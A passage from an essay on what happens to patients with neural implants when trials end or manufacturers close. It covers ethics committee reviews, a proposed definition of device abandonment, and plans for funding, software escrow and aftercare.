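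The word "explantation" causes trouble as well. Only three publications defined it, and 44 used it or related terms for things like replacing a battery or reinstalling the system. A high explantation rate could therefore describe patients who gave up on a treatment or patients who liked it enough to get a new battery. (The review itself makes a slip about NeuroVista, describing its device as one that stimulated the brain.)

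Ethics committees could ask about removal before a trial begins. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked 11 Dutch committees how they had assessed trials of such devices. Only three agreed to answer, which left 29 trial protocols:

- The committees discussed removal in 8.
- They discussed access to the device after the trial in 12, and care and support in 13. (The paper gives the latter as 10.34%, but 13 of 29 is 45%.)
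- They discussed psychological harm in 8, though mostly harm from implantation.
- They discussed who was responsible for what in 18.

When the committees said little about DBS and spinal cord stimulators, it was often because they regarded these devices as standard care that patients could continue to receive through the health system. That works for an approved device from a financially stable company, but not if the company closes or the trial adds an experimental algorithm that ordinary clinics can't program.

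Committees that raised the issue sometimes achieved a lot. One objected to a plan to remove implants after a year, arguing that participants who benefited should be able to keep them. Another told researchers to use a standard contract that would stop the manufacturer from withdrawing its financial support if the manufacturer considered the treatment impractical. Participants in one spinal cord trial, however, learned about their options only after the trial had finished. Eight of the 11 committees are missing, so the typical response is unknown.

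### What counts as abandonment

Patients, doctors and companies may disagree about whether a closure amounts to abandonment. After a Royal Society meeting in September 2023, a group of 11 people that included two patients with implants tried to define it. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, say that any one of four failures is enough:

1. Nobody told the patient, as part of consent, what plans existed for medical, technical and financial support, or that there were none.
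2. Those responsible did not provide reasonable support up to the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
3. Nobody dealt with an immediate need, such as an infection or reprogramming, that could make the device unsafe or less effective.
4. A trial failed, the consent process had not covered continued access, and the organisers made no reasonable effort to help patients who were benefiting.

The definition has little published evidence behind it. The group searched one database, found 734 articles and judged seven relevant. Even those seven included a study of how disconnected wires behave in MRI scanners and another on the cost of infections. The definition is the considered opinion of 11 people. Several of them, including Gilbert, had already written about these problems, and some had ties to device companies.

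The definition is still useful because it separates bad luck from neglect. Participants in a failed trial have not been abandoned if they knew it might stop, heard promptly when it did and got help finding other treatment. By that standard, NeuroVista's closure was not automatically abandonment. The team explained the problem to Leggett and arranged the removal. Whether they met their other duties depends on what the consent form had said and whether anyone made a serious effort to keep her device running. The lack of counselling counts against them, although the definition doesn't mention psychological support.

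The second failure also leaves a gap. Someone whose stimulator works well on the last day of its labelled lifetime will need a replacement the next day, but a company could satisfy the definition and then stop making replacements.

### What to arrange before surgery

American patients can't rely on the courts to fill these gaps. Foulkes and colleagues describe *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), in which people with Parkinson's disease asked for an order making Amgen continue providing an experimental drug after it ended the trial. The court refused because Amgen had not signed the patients' consent forms, the researchers could not make promises on its behalf, and the company had no special duty to put the patients' interests first. The judges were also unsure that the drug was safe. A court might treat a brain implant differently, but patients shouldn't count on that when deciding whether to have surgery.

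Written plans for continued access are now common. Foulkes and colleagues cite an international survey in which 88% of researchers running implant trials had included one in their ethics application, and 77% had put one in the consent form. But a plan may offer very little. Under many consent forms, patients must ask their insurer to cover the cost and pay it themselves if the insurer refuses. A useful plan would contain at least five things.

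Foulkes and colleagues report proposals to make grant applicants budget for care after a trial. A company should put its share in a trust that its creditors cannot reach, because a bankrupt company is unlikely to be able to pay what it promised. The money should cover check-ups, batteries and removal.

The sponsor should store enough chargers, handsets and generators for the people who already have the implant. Connectors shared across manufacturers would help even more. Cavuoto, who edits a neurotechnology newsletter, describes a patient who worries that her manufacturer may one day be unable to supply a battery and that she can't choose another device. The patient wants companies to make their products compatible.

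**Software access.** The company should deposit its programming software, passwords and technical instructions with an independent organisation, which would release them to hospitals if the company closed. This would have helped Möllmann-Bohle. The money set aside must also pay for an engineer to fix security flaws. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) asks whether manufacturers should retain intellectual property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. A deposit agreement could protect patients before lawyers settle that question.

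**A choice to keep or remove the device.** One Dutch committee recommended telling participants their options before the trial starts: full removal, partial removal, keeping the implant running with support, or keeping it switched off. Clinicians should ask again near the end of the trial, when the patient knows what the device is like. People like Galvin also need the option of early removal. Prices can distort the choice. Zhao and Lin point out that the Chinese province of Hubei lists a standard fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface, but has no equivalent arrangement for keeping one.

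The patient should know which clinician will see her if the company closes, and who will take over if that clinician leaves. The clinician should keep a copy of her settings and recordings and, for adaptive DBS, a tested continuous setting.

### Who would pay, and would it stop trials?

The fairest starting point is for the sponsor to pay while a device remains experimental, since it decides to run the trial and stands to profit if the device succeeds. In some Dutch spinal cord trials, the sponsor already pays for removal and support for a fixed period, and the insurer then takes over. American insurers often refuse to pay for experimental devices, so patients there would need the sponsor to pay for longer. Where a government grant pays for the trial, the funder should cover the aftercare too, because a university laboratory can't be expected to find the money after its grant has ended.

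The main objection is that such duties would discourage companies from running trials, and the *Abney* court gave this as one reason for refusing the patients' request. If fewer trials take place, people with untreated illnesses lose out, and interviews with trial participants won't record their loss. Small companies would find the duties hardest to afford.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct costs need not be prohibitive. Suppose each patient needs $2,000 of clinic visits a year for ten years and one operation costing $30,000. These figures are invented, but for all fifteen NeuroVista patients the total would be:

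```
15 × (10 × $2,000 + $30,000) = $750,000
```

That is about 1% of the $70 million NeuroVista spent. The cost of keeping engineers and a production line available for a handful of people is harder to reduce, and could easily exceed the calculated total. A stock of spare parts would help for a few years, but batteries can't be stored indefinitely. A lifetime guarantee would probably stop some trials of devices that only one small company can make.

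Foulkes and colleagues reply that abandonment also deters trials, because people will hesitate to volunteer if they hear that earlier participants were left without help. That is plausible, but they do not measure either effect. Patients with severe illnesses may volunteer anyway because they have run out of treatments. Fear of abandonment would then put little pressure on sponsors to support participants.

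A limited duty would meet much of the objection. The sponsor could guarantee support for the device's labelled lifetime to patients who benefit, and pay for safe removal or replacement after that. A sponsor that can't afford even removal isn't ready to implant the device in people. Companies could pool the risk through insurance, so that patients would still have some support if their device's maker failed.
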